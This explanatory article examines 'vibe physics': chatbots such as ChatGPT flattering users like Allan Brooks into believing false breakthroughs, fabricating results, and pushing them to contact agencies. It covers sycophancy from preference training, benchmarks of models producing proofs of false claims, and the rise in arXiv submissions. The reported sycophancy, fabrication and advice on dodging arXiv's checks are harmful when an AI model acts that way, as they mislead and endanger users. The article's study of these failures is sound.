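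In July 2025, Travis Kalanick, a co-founder of Uber, said on the *All-In* podcast that he had been exploring the edge of quantum physics with ChatGPT and Grok and had come close to some interesting breakthroughs. He offered no result that a physicist could check. He named the practice "vibe physics", after "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in words and an AI system writes it. Woit (2025), in *Various and Sundry*, uses the term more broadly for people who convince themselves that they can solve fundamental scientific problems by chatting with an LLM.

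The astrophysicist and science writer Ethan Siegel called vibe physics the ultimate example of AI slop. In the passage that Eise quotes, Siegel argues that LLMs mislead users about how plausible their ideas are, partly because developers design chatbots to keep the conversation going. He adds that LLMs cannot even recover the known laws of physics from large sets of data. LLMs have since become much better at research-level problems, but even a capable model can mislead someone by agreeing with a bad idea.

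### From a vague idea to a finished paper

Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Cobourg, Ontario, had an exchange with ChatGPT in May 2025 that shows most of the steps. It took 300 hours over 21 days, according to Futurism, and the transcript is about 3,000 pages long. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) follows the exchange from the first question.

Brooks watched a video about π with his eight-year-old son. That night he asked ChatGPT what mathematicians find when they calculate more digits, and remarked that mathematics seemed like "a 2D approach to a 4D world". The remark has no definite meaning, but ChatGPT called it insightful and restated it as a deep problem about mathematics and physical reality. An LLM writes a reply by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, given everything written so far, and the likely words after a remark about dimensions come from physics and philosophy. ChatGPT therefore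 repeated Brooks's own thought in the vocabulary of people who had studied the subject.

He then suggested that numbers might change over time. Within 36 messages, ChatGPT had told him that he had "pierced the veil" and was putting into words what advanced thinkers in physics were only beginning to whisper. When Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional, it answered, "Not even remotely crazy". When he said he hadn't finished high school, it brought up Leonardo da Vinci. It also offered to help name the theory and suggested "chronoarithmics", though its spelling varied. The name made a string of loose remarks look like a single theory that somebody could test or publish.

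Equations usually come next. Suppose a user says that gravity is the memory of space. A chatbot can easily turn this into

F = (G m₁m₂ / r²) × (1 + λS),

where the first factor is Newton's law of gravitation, S is the "memory" of the region and λ sets the strength of its effect. Plenty of serious papers contain formulas of this shape. The units are right if λS is a pure number, and if λS is small enough, the formula fits the data as well as Newton's law does, because it practically is Newton's law. But the user's idea doesn't tell anyone how to measure S or how large λ should be, so the formula predicts nothing new. Many real examples are worse. On the forum LessWrong, eggsyntax (2025), in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, describes theories that add together quantities with different units, which is as meaningless as adding a length to a temperature.

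The chatbot can then offer a test. For the theory of spatial memory, it might write a short program that assumes values for λ and S, calculates the force and plots a curve slightly different from Newton's. The curve follows from the assumed values, so it can't support them, but it looks like confirmation of the theory to a user who can't read the code. Sometimes the chatbot makes up plausible results without running any calculation.

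ChatGPT had Brooks apply chronoarithmics to the knapsack problem, the problem of finding the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. He ran the code for hours on his old laptop with no idea what it was doing. ChatGPT then told him the theory had also broken the encryption that protects banks and governments.

Finally, the chatbot helps the person present the theory and suggests where to send it. On the third day it told Brooks that he had something worth patenting. On 15 May he sent documents that ChatGPT had prepared to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and other institutions. He also wrote to cryptographers on LinkedIn, where, at ChatGPT's suggestion, he now called himself an independent cryptography researcher. One expert sent him some puzzles to solve and then stopped answering. Nobody else replied, which might have made him doubt the theory, but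 ChatGPT told him that a security agency was probably watching him.

In physics, the natural place to post such a theory is arXiv. Ginsparg was hiking in the Adirondacks with his son, who wondered how people outside research know about the site. The son asked a chatbot on his phone, "How do I publicize my new theory of the universe?" Singh recounts that a few prompts produced a journal-style abstract, a complete LaTeX paper with figures and references, and instructions for submitting it to arXiv. When the son asked whether his lack of research and expertise would be a problem, the chatbot advised him to register with an institutional email address.

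This took less than five minutes, and nobody had entered any physics. The demonstration skips the weeks of conversation that someone like Brooks goes through, but it shows how little effort the last steps now take. A chatbot will help on request with the obstacles that used to keep most outsiders off arXiv.

Milton also describes a man who spent five months and more than $25,000 on computing equipment after a chatbot persuaded him that he was on the way to a grand unified theory of physics. Programmers he hired found only blocks of meaningless pseudo-code, each saved over the one before. By January 2026 Brooks was helping to run a support group of more than 200 people, some of them relatives of users. People join such a group because something went wrong, so its size is weak evidence of how often chatbots have this effect.

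### Why chatbots agree

Sycophancy is an LLM's tendency to agree with and praise the user whatever the idea's merits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes it as telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true and helpful. Much of it comes from how developers use human approval in training.

Developers first train an LLM to predict text and then adjust it so that people like its replies. In a common method, raters see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, which gives each reply a score r such that

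P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that score highly. If raters like agreement, replies that agree with the user score highly. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that both human feedback and reward models favour persuasive but untruthful replies.

A mild preference among raters for agreeable replies can have a large effect on a chatbot. If raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 60 per cent of the time, the reward model scores that reply higher by log(60/40) ≈ 0.41. In the textbook version of the method, training multiplies the odds of one reply over another by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in their scores and a smaller β lets the chatbot move further from its starting point. With β = 0.1, the odds of the agreeable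 reply rise by a factor of about 58, so a chatbot that began by agreeing half the time would end up doing so 98 per cent of the time. A chatbot can therefore learn to flatter without anyone intending it, though real training is messier than this and developers can correct for the bias.

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that gave more weight to user satisfaction. Users complained that ChatGPT now flattered them constantly, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Brooks's conversation began about a week later, so the withdrawal had not solved the problem. ChatGPT had also recently gained a better memory of users' earlier chats, which gave it more personal material to use. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, applied the company's safety tools to a conversation of more than 200 messages between Brooks and ChatGPT. According to Milton, the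 tools flagged 86 per cent of ChatGPT's messages for unwavering agreement and 91 per cent for flattering Brooks as unique. Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025, alleging that it had designed ChatGPT to be addictive, deceptive and sycophantic. OpenAI called his experience heartbreaking and said it was improving how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress.

Long conversations make correction harder. Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025) quotes Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, on how difficult it can be for a chatbot to recognise that a long exchange has become absurd. This is plausible because an LLM bases each reply on the text so far, and after hundreds of messages about a historic discovery, the most likely continuation is another such message.

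A chatbot's tendency to please the user only partly explains why it writes pages of derivation for a false claim. *Euston* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) also points to how developers train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers reward these models for solving problems, and the models get no reward if they give no answer. The resulting habit of producing an answer works well for sound problems, but when a claim is false, it leads the model to write a confident derivation anyway.

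### How often models "prove" false statements

Researchers can measure sycophancy more cleanly in mathematics than in physics, because they can be certain that a statement is false. Petrov and colleagues began with more than 600 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2025. An LLM then used the official solutions to write false but plausible versions, and a medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad edited them and discarded the bad ones. In one original problem, the task is to find all functions on a certain set of large integers that satisfy f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y). In the altered version, the task is to prove that a nonzero function satisfies the equation, though none exists.

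The team gave ten models the resulting 504 false statements and counted how often each produced a supposed proof. Another LLM sorted the replies, and its sorting agreed with human judgements 95 per cent of the time. GPT-5 did best, but still produced false proofs for 29 per cent of the statements. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 37.5 per cent and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 70.2 per cent.

On the proof problems, GPT-5 accepted the false version 21.5 per cent of the time when it could solve the original and 47.7 per cent when it could not. Questions about quantum gravity are usually ones the model can't settle, so that is where it seems least likely to reject a false claim. The researchers also edited conversations so that a false theorem appeared to be the model's own suggestion, and models then "proved" it more often, by up to 15.6 percentage points. Brooks's conversation was similar within days, because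 ChatGPT had supplied his theory's name and most of its content.

*BrokenMath* used competition problems, while a newer test, BrokenArXiv, alters claims from the abstracts of recent research papers so that they are false if the papers are right. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports results for 87 such claims from February to April 2026. A model passes if it identifies the claim as false or reports that it can't prove it. The table compares these results with the same models' scores on research questions with a definite answer.

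| Model | Research questions answered correctly | False claims the model did not pretend to prove |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.1% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 59.8% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 4.5% |

The models differ far more in how often they produced bogus proofs of false claims (last column) than in how well they answered research questions. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the questions almost equally well, but Gemini produced bogus proofs of many more false claims, so mathematical skill alone evidently doesn't prevent this.

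The problem has shrunk in at least some models. The share of false claims for which OpenAI's model produced a supposed proof fell from 62 per cent with GPT-5.4 to 28 per cent with GPT-5.5. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that sycophancy was much lower in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6. Developers have released stronger models since the BrokenArXiv results appeared, so the table probably no longer describes the best ones. These tests also consist of single requests to prove something, so they measure how readily a model invents support when a user asks for it but show little about what happens after a user and a chatbot have encouraged each other for three weeks.

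Simple instructions can help. When Petrov and colleagues told models to check whether a problem was correct before solving it, DeepSeek-V3.1 improved by 34 percentage points. Asking models to report their confidence hardly helped.

Training a model to be more sceptical can also make it reject true claims, which could discourage an amateur with a good idea. A test made up only of false claims would miss this problem, because a model that calls everything false would get a perfect score. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained a small model on 3,026 pairs of true and corrupted statements from arXiv papers and tested it on 200 true and 200 false ones. Before training, it called about 38 per cent of each kind false. Afterwards, it rejected 79 per cent of the false statements, but also 51.5 per cent of the true ones. Anthropic noticed a milder form of this trade-off in Claude Sonnet 5, which gave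 slightly more "wet blanket" replies, meaning excessively discouraging or dismissive ones.

There is less evidence from physics. Eise tried to get ChatGPT 5 to argue that time dilation in relativity is inconsistent. At first it wouldn't support the claim, and when Eise asked for arguments, it kept describing them as a sceptic's view. The result is encouraging, but relativity is among the best-tested theories in physics, and a model can learn from the many online replies to its critics. It has no such replies to learn from when a theory is newly invented.

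### Advice for people who think they have a breakthrough

The LessWrong post by eggsyntax is for people who believe they have made a discovery with an LLM. The warning signs it lists include a long conversation or a chatbot with memory switched on, no earlier peer-reviewed work in the field, ideas combined from several fields, words such as "quantum", "recursive" and "coherence", and assurances from the chatbot that the user isn't crazy. Brooks's case shows most of these signs.

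The first test takes only a few minutes. The user gives a written description of the theory to a different LLM, ideally from a new account with memory off, and decides in advance how much weight to give its answer. In the suggested prompt, the user asks whether the project is valid and new and whether the mathematics is correct, mentions that LLMs have fooled some people into thinking they were doing research, and asks how far this is such a case. The prompt doesn't reveal that the theory is the user's own, because LLMs often respond to that with validation. The post warns against taking the criticism back to the original chatbot, which will probably explain it away.

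Brooks asked Google's Gemini about his theory twice, with opposite results. He first described it in leading terms, and Gemini replied that if it was viable, he would be a modern-day Einstein. On 24 May he opened a new chat and asked about the discovery as a hypothetical, and Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He then passed messages between Gemini and ChatGPT for half an hour, until ChatGPT conceded that none of it was true.

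One man's experience can't show how reliable the test is, but it shows how much can depend on the wording. eggsyntax later wrote in the comments of plans to stop recommending Gemini because its answers became flattering even with the neutral prompt. A favourable verdict is weak evidence whatever the wording, since most of the models in the table produced bogus proofs of most of the false claims they received. Asking for criticism should make this less likely, but a false theory could still pass.

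The next, harder test requires the author to state a specific, quantitative hypothesis, design an experiment that could refute it, publish the prediction before collecting any data, and then run the experiment. For the theory of spatial memory, this would mean giving λ and S definite values and naming a measurement that should differ from Newton's prediction by a stated amount. Most theories of this kind fail before the experiment because nobody can say what the values should be. If the idea survives, the post recommends a short, plain write-up and a polite request for feedback, with no claims about the idea's importance.

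Charlie Steiner objected in the comments that these requirements describe science too narrowly. Scientists also explain existing results, build equipment and leave experiments to others. Steiner would ask instead whether the author knows the state of the art, which in particle physics means knowing the Standard Model and the mathematics needed to use it. This test is close to what arXiv's moderators looked for and probably better describes how physicists judge one another. But someone who has been fooled can easily overestimate their knowledge, particularly when a chatbot praises it. eggsyntax mostly agreed with Steiner but kept the stricter rule, because people who had been fooled would assume any exception applied to them.

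Another commenter's experience supports that worry. This reader found the post while working on a project that matched its warning signs, and felt "crushed and humiliated". They then half decided that the warning did not apply, because the AI had only helped to organise the reasoning, and carried on. None of the experts they contacted replied. They finally decided to write a paper for peer review, because referees would at least have to evaluate it. They also thought that warnings like this could discourage people with sensible ideas.

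### Outsiders who are right

Some readers responded to the post by mocking any use of LLMs in science. eggsyntax added a note disagreeing, because an idea is right or wrong regardless of how someone came up with it. An amateur has since used ChatGPT, for example, to solve a math problem that had been open for 60 years. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, ChatGPT used a formula that was well known in related areas but that nobody had thought to apply to this kind of question. The mathematician Jared Lichtman said the raw proof was "actually quite poor", and an expert had to work out what it meant. Lichtman and Terence Tao then shortened it, and they already see other uses for the idea.

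This amateur started from a much better position than Brooks. Mathematicians had already stated the problem exactly and wanted the answer, and they could check the proof without doing an experiment. A chatbot-built theory of gravity usually answers a question no physicist has asked, in terms too vague to check. Outsiders who want a fair hearing would do better to start with a problem specialists have already posed.

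In *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?*, Hahnel (2026) makes a broader case for letting outsiders publish. He compares 1,000 papers, 100 of them useful, with 100,000 papers, 1,000 of them useful. The proportion of useful papers falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but science gains ten times as many useful contributions if somebody can find them. Hahnel recognises that the benefit depends heavily on this condition. If he generated a paper on gravity without being able to judge its mathematics and invited physicists to comment, he would be asking them to do far more work than he had done, and he could produce another twenty papers before they finished the first.

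He therefore wants authors to check their work with AI before asking other people to. An amateur who does this needs to choose the model carefully, because the models in the table produced bogus proofs for 28 to more than 95 per cent of the false claims they were given.

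## How much has the volume of papers risen, and why are weak ones harder to spot?

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, a record. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, published these totals when arXiv limited how many papers each author may submit. She attributed part of the increase to AI tools that make some research tasks faster and easier.

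Submissions to arXiv doubled between 2016 and 2024, growing by about 10 per cent a year, then doubled again in two years, growing by about 40 per cent a year. Singh gives a total of 26,000 for September 2025, so submissions rose by about 26 per cent in the first of those two years and 55 per cent in the second. At the pre-2024 rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026, almost 16,000 fewer than it did. That difference roughly measures how unusual the recent growth is, but it is not a count of papers written with AI.

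Growth was fastest in computer science. According to 闻乐 (2026) of the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, cs.AI, arXiv's section for artificial intelligence, grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while other sections roughly doubled. Avasthi (2026) also gives the sixfold figure for cs.AI. Gault (2026) applies it to computer science as a whole, which is hard to reconcile with arXiv's totals. If computer science had supplied even a third of all submissions in 2024, a sixfold rise would have brought its submissions alone to twice arXiv's 2024 total.

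### Counts for theoretical high-energy physics

The mathematician Peter Woit of Columbia University has counted papers in hep-th, and his first attempt went wrong. In February 2026 he searched arXiv by date and found that submissions had nearly doubled within a couple of months. A reader, Jerry Ling, pointed out that the search dated each paper by its latest version, so a paper from 2020 that its author revised in January 2026 counted as a January 2026 paper. Woit, in *Looks Like it is Happening…* (2026), added a correction and new counts:

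| Period | Counted by latest version | Counted by first submission |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 → December 2025 | 780 → 1,192 (+53%) | 815 → 855 (+5%) |
| January 2025 → January 2026 | 659 → 1,137 (+73%) | 544 → 617 (+13%) |
| First half of February 2025 → 2026 | 333 → 581 (+74%) | 276 → 311 (+13%) |

In *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, Chang (2026) had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, repeat the searches. It confirmed Woit's figures within minutes, but the doubling largely disappeared when it counted papers by date of first submission.

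Fowlie (2026) wrote a short simulation to explain the false surge. In it, physicists post about 250 papers a month for five years and revise each one once, about six months later. Counting papers by the date of their latest version gives about 250 for a typical past month, because that month's own papers have moved to later months and older papers have replaced them. The final month also has about 250 revised papers, plus nearly all of its 250 new ones, which nobody has revised yet, so its total is close to 500, twice the true rate. The AI-written summary of Chang's data described the surge in revisions as a real trend, possibly caused by authors using AI to revise their papers. That explanation is unnecessary, because the simulation produces a surge without any change in how often physicists post or revise.

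The corrected increase was small enough that some of it could be due to chance. If papers arrive independently at a steady rate, two monthly totals of this size typically differ by about √(544 + 617) ≈ 34. The January totals differed by 73, which suggests a real increase but doesn't prove one.

The evidence became much stronger over the summer. Woit's *HEP-TH and AI* (2026) reports that hep-th was receiving about a third more papers than in earlier years, counting by first-submission date and excluding papers cross-listed from other sections. In August the increase over the previous year was 49 per cent. Chance can't plausibly explain a rise that large in a section with hundreds of papers a month. Hep-th was also growing almost as fast as arXiv as a whole, even though computer science gets most of the attention.

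The cause is less certain. In February the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder warned in the comments on Woit's blog that arXiv's endorsement and moderation rules had changed, and that the number of scientists was growing, especially in China. Woit replied that this growth would affect the figures over longer periods. He is probably right, because the increase in papers went from 13 to 49 per cent in seven months. arXiv's rules also became stricter in 2026, which should have reduced the count. AI is the most likely explanation, but the evidence for it is mostly the timing. When Woit looked through the new papers, he found relatively few that advertised reliance on AI-generated results.

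### Rejected and held papers

Counts like Woit's include only the papers that arXiv posted. arXiv rejected just under 1 per cent of physics submissions in 2014–15, and its rejection rate has climbed sharply since 2023. Ginsparg told Singh that the rise came mainly from new submitters, not established contributors "going to the dark side". CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that the number of papers held for review had risen even faster than rejection rates. arXiv often ends up rejecting these papers. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, said they put a major strain on staff and volunteers, but neither he nor Ginsparg gave a current rejection rate.

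The 40,363 submissions of September 2026 led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. Other people's papers can then wait for days or weeks. His description fits Ginsparg's account if many of those authors are new to arXiv, but he did not say that they are.

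Some of the weakest papers may never reach arXiv. One commenter on Woit's blog wrote that authors send egregiously bad AI-written papers to journals instead, and that if a journal accepts one, its author can use the acceptance to get it onto arXiv. Hossenfelder expected quick rejections to rise along with submissions, in which case public counts show only a small part of the problem. Neither gave figures.

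### What the extra papers contain

Submission counts can't show how much crank work, thin but correct work, and good work that physicists finished sooner have each added to the growth. There is some evidence that all three contributed, but nobody has measured the proportions.

Physicists who use AI tools say it saves them time. Emil Martinec, commenting on Woit's blog, called Claude tremendously useful for numerical work he had avoided because it took too much effort to learn. He added, half-jokingly, that it also makes mistakes "an order of magnitude faster than I can", so he can explore many possibilities and concentrate on the best. Another commenter, Chethan Krishnan, said LLMs had made it much easier to enter unfamiliar subfields. Avasthi argues that such gains should bring arXiv more papers from honest researchers, because someone with AI tools can get from a question to a result in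 days instead of months.

Thin papers probably account for a large part of the growth too. arXiv reported an increase in papers of narrow scope and in "salami papers", in which researchers split one study into several articles. Martinec expected more uninspired and derivative work in hep-th. Woit skimmed the August papers and found no sign that they were better or more interesting than before, "rather the opposite". This is weak evidence, since he only skimmed them and is a longtime critic of the field, but Kevin Zhou, a physicist in a neighbouring area, had a similar impression. Zhou wrote in February that his journal club was having trouble finding new papers worth discussing. He noticed more papers that calculated "random things in random models". He hadn't noticed a rise in volume until he read Woit's post, and there may not have been one. The January count he gave for his own section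 was 51 per cent above the previous year's, but he posted it before Ling's correction and may have made the same mistake as Woit.

Zhou also kept a folder of papers that he thought an LLM had written badly. He tries to skim everything in one small area of particle physics, and found the first in late 2024. It combined big claims with trivial content, such as a plot of e^(−x), and its equations were standard ones from unrelated parts of physics. Its authors had produced four such papers in a month, all in different fields. During 2025 the rate in his area rose from one a month to one a week, and in 2026 he stopped keeping track. Many of the authors were inexperienced students or very old physicists who had not supervised anyone for a long time. His folder is not a representative sample, and he could recognise only the papers whose flaws were obvious. Still, one a week is a lot for specialists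 who try to read everything in a small area.

### The study by Kusumegi and colleagues

The most detailed evidence on how LLMs have affected scientists' output covers an earlier period. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, published in *Science*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), including Ginsparg, analysed 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. About 1.2 million were from arXiv, 221,000 from the biology server bioRxiv and 676,000 from SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. They excluded arXiv's main AI sections so that the boom in AI research would not inflate their estimate of output, which left 859,000 arXiv papers.

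The team inferred LLM use from the words in each abstract. They took abstracts from 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them. Comparing the two versions showed how often each word occurs in human sentences and in LLM sentences. For a new abstract, the method estimates α, the fraction of sentences that an LLM wrote or changed, by finding the value that makes this sum as large as possible:

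Σ log[(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x)]

The sum runs over the abstract's sentences. P(x) is the probability of sentence x given human word frequencies, and Q(x) is its probability given the LLM's. If a word occurs in one human sentence in 1,000 but in one LLM sentence in 50, its presence makes a sentence 20 times more probable under Q than under P, which raises the estimate of α. Kusumegi and colleagues classified an abstract as LLM-assisted if α was above 0.1, because abstracts above roughly that level became more common after 2022 and those below it became less common.

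This method detects only wording, so it can't distinguish a physicist who used an LLM to improve their English from an amateur who asked one for a theory of gravity. It also almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit an LLM's text.

The team followed authors who had posted at least four preprints between 2018 and 2021, and counted an author as an LLM adopter from their first flagged abstract onwards. The team then compared the change in each adopter's monthly output with the change among similar authors who never had a flagged abstract. Adopters' output rose relative to the others by 36.2 per cent on arXiv, 52.9 per cent on bioRxiv and 59.8 per cent on SSRN.

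Output generally rose more for authors who were less likely to be native English speakers. The estimated increases ranged from 23.7 per cent for authors on arXiv with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89.3 per cent for authors on bioRxiv with Asian names at Asian institutions. Some of the added output is therefore probably work that scientists could already do but were slow to write up in a second language.

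Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to prove that LLMs caused the increase. Authors choose when to start using an LLM, which may be just as a project begins to produce papers. An author in a productive period also posts more abstracts that the detector could flag, so the apparent date of adoption may partly reflect higher output. The team still found an increase when they varied the detection threshold and method, but these checks can't fully remove the problem.

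The findings are also of little use for understanding crank papers, because the team followed only authors with at least four earlier preprints. This excluded newcomers, who account for most of the rise in rejections, according to Ginsparg.

An increase of 36 per cent is also too small to explain arXiv's recent growth. If every author had started using an LLM between September 2024 and September 2026 and increased their output by 36 per cent, submissions would have risen by about 64 per cent, including ordinary growth of about 10 per cent a year. They actually rose by 96 per cent, even though many authors had started using LLMs before 2024. The difference probably comes from newcomers and from better tools, since the study's data end before developers released the reasoning models and research agents that scientists use now.

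### How polished prose lost its value as a sign

Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether readers can still use an author's writing as a clue to the quality of the work. They scored each abstract of at least 100 words with a standard readability formula, reversed so that a higher score means harder text:

complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835

An abstract with 20 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores about −34, and one with 25 words per sentence and 2.1 syllables per word scores about −4. The team's rough measure of quality was whether a preprint from 2023 or later had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

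Among papers without signs of LLM use, those with more complex abstracts were more likely to be published, but among LLM-assisted papers, they were less likely to be. LLM-assisted abstracts were also more complex on average. These patterns held on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. The reversal remained when the team allowed for the paper's field and the month it appeared, and it also appeared when they measured promotional language instead of complexity.

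Many things besides quality affect whether a preprint gets published, and the team could not rule them all out. As a further check, they repeated the analysis using referees' scores as the measure of quality. The scores came from 28,000 reports on the 7,243 papers reviewed for the 2024 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. More complex abstracts were again associated with better scores for papers written without LLMs and worse scores for LLM-assisted ones.

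The formula measures word and sentence length, which is only loosely related to polish. LLM text can be fluent and still hard to read. Claudine Gartenberg and colleagues found that submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* rose by 42 per cent after ChatGPT's release, and that submissions with heavier AI use tended to have longer words, more jargon and lower readability. *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026) quotes them calling this result counterintuitive, because authors often assume AI will improve their writing.

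The reversal has at least two possible explanations. A high complexity score on an LLM-assisted paper may mean that the model wrote most of the abstract, and authors who leave most of the writing to a model may also have less to report. Or referees may simply dislike prose that sounds like a chatbot, in which case they would mark down some good papers as well. The study can't separate these explanations because both of its tests measure quality by reviewers' decisions.

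Ginsparg made a similar point to Singh two months before the article appeared. He said reviewers subliminally treat good prose as a signal of quality, and "with LLMs, that signal could be inverted". As a co-author of the study, he presumably drew on some of the same data, so his remark is not independent confirmation. He added that in the papers he had seen, the abstract and even single paragraphs could look reasonable, and a reader found out that something was badly wrong only by trying to follow the logic. Grand claims from the introduction were often missing from the conclusion. Zhou had noticed much the same thing in the papers in his folder. Their explanations of why the new idea mattered were increasingly coherent, but the logic disappeared in the middle, where the idea was supposed to be justified.

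Good prose was once evidence of an author's training because it took untrained people so much effort to produce. Economists call such a sign a costly signal. It separates good candidates from bad ones when the effort is worthwhile for the good ones but too great for the bad ones. Suppose an author is willing to spend up to three months preparing a paper. A trained physicist with a result can write it up in the field's style in two weeks, while an amateur would first need years to learn that style. The physicist will write the paper and the amateur usually won't, so a reader who sees the right style can infer training, even though style has no effect on whether the physics is correct.

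With an LLM, writing a paper that looks professional takes almost no effort. Raphael Wimmer, a computer scientist at the University of Regensburg, used an OpenAI tool called Prism to write up an experiment he had never performed, and it took 54 seconds. Because anyone can now produce a polished paper, polish no longer distinguishes serious work from weak work.

The effect on a reader's judgement follows from Bayes' rule:

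odds that the paper is sound, given good prose = odds before reading × (share of sound papers with good prose ÷ share of unsound papers with good prose)

Suppose 90 per cent of sound papers and 10 per cent of unsound ones used to be well written. Good prose would then have raised the odds that a paper was sound by a factor of nine. If LLMs raise both shares to 95 per cent, good prose no longer changes those odds.

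Polished prose would change from a sign of a sound paper to a warning sign if unsound papers had it more often than sound ones. This could happen if careful authors keep writing their own papers, with the usual imperfections, while those with the least to say let an LLM write everything. If 60 per cent of sound papers and 90 per cent of unsound papers had polished prose, seeing it would cut the odds that a paper is sound by a third. Kusumegi and colleagues' results are consistent with something like this for complex prose. But polished prose is also common among competent physicists who use LLMs to help with their English, so a reader who rejected every polished paper would reject many sound ones.

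Other signs that arXiv's moderators relied on, such as suitable references, have also become easy to produce. Kusumegi and colleagues found that after adopting an LLM, arXiv authors cited 14.1 per cent more books and somewhat more recent work. They interpret this as a sign that LLMs help scientists find a wider range of literature, which may well be true. But a moderator can no longer infer from a broad reference list that the author has read the works on it.

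Formal mathematics can mislead referees in the same way. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim, whom Woit quotes in *Theoretical Physics Slop*, expects more "papers that pass peer review because they look technically correct". Checking a calculation still takes a specialist's time, and Ginsparg now says that even skimming the full text is often not enough to recognise slop. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors will instead rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, which would reduce the advantage that scientists outside the English-speaking world have gained from LLMs.

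### How more unsound papers weaken a filter

If more unsound papers were submitted, more would get through, even if moderators and referees were as good as ever at spotting them. Nobody knows the real numbers, so the ones used here are made up. Suppose a filter passes 95 per cent of sound papers and 10 per cent of unsound ones.

Suppose 900 sound and 100 unsound papers arrive. The filter accepts 855 of the sound ones and 10 of the unsound ones, so about 1 per cent of accepted papers are unsound. If the number of unsound papers rises to 900 while the number of sound ones stays the same, the filter accepts 90 unsound papers, and their share of accepted papers rises to about 10 per cent. If LLMs also make unsound papers harder to spot, so that the filter accepts 40 per cent of them, 360 get through and the share reaches about 30 per cent.

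| Sound papers submitted | Unsound papers submitted | Unsound papers that pass | Total accepted | Unsound share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 10% | 865 | 1.2% |
| 900 | 900 | 10% | 945 | 9.5% |
| 900 | 900 | 40% | 1,215 | 29.6% |
| 1,700 | 100 | 10% | 1,625 | 0.6% |

The first change comes from a fall in the base rate, the share of submitted papers that are sound, from 90 to 50 per cent. Even with the same filter, a reader who trusted accepted papers because they were nearly always sound would now be wrong about eight times as often. The second change comes from the filter accepting a larger share of the unsound papers.

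This creates much more work, because rejections rise faster than submissions. In the first row the filter rejects 135 papers, 45 of them sound. In the second it rejects 855, more than six times as many, although submissions have less than doubled. To let through only 10 unsound papers again, it would have to pass just 1.1 per cent of the 900 unsound submissions. Moderators could try to achieve this by being stricter with everyone, but each percentage point they added to the rejection rate for sound papers would exclude nine more of them.

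The last row has the same 1,800 submissions as the second and third, but all 800 additional papers are sound, and the unsound share falls to 0.6 per cent. So you can't tell from the number of submissions whether the literature has become less reliable. The number of accepted papers isn't much better. It rises by 40 per cent between the first row and the third, entirely because more unsound papers get through, but 40 per cent more sound papers would have raised it by almost as much. Woit's 49 per cent for hep-th in August could have come about either way, and the only way to find out is to read a sample of the papers closely enough to check the physics.

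## What does a plausible but wrong AI-assisted physics paper look like?

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, missed the main fault in one AI-assisted paper when he first criticised it. In *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), a post on his blog superposer, he initially complained only that the paper answered a question physicists had settled 35 years earlier. He had no reason to doubt its mathematics. He added an update on 7 December after realising that the paper's central test did not address its question.

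In *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2025), Stephen Hsu, a professor of theoretical physics at Michigan State University, concluded that making quantum mechanics nonlinear brings it into conflict with relativity. *Physics Letters B* accepted the paper after peer review. Hsu announced on his blog, in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, that GPT-5 had supplied the paper's main idea, which he believed was a first for a published article in theoretical physics. Greg Brockman of OpenAI spread the news, and about half a million people viewed Hsu's post on X.

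Hsu's claim is unreliable, but it is not a crank claim. He has published physics for more than 35 years, and his paper cites the main earlier results on the subject. He also corresponded with one critic and answered two others in the comments on their blogs.

### Can quantum mechanics be nonlinear?

In quantum mechanics, the state of a system, written Ψ, contains everything anyone can know about it. The Schrödinger equation describes how the state changes with time:

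iħ dΨ/dt = HΨ

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and H, the Hamiltonian, is the operator that determines how Ψ changes over time. Because H does not depend on Ψ, the equation is linear, and the sum of two solutions is also a solution. Kibble (1978), in *Relativistic Models of Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, pointed out that every other linear law in physics is an approximation, so it is reasonable to ask whether this one is too.

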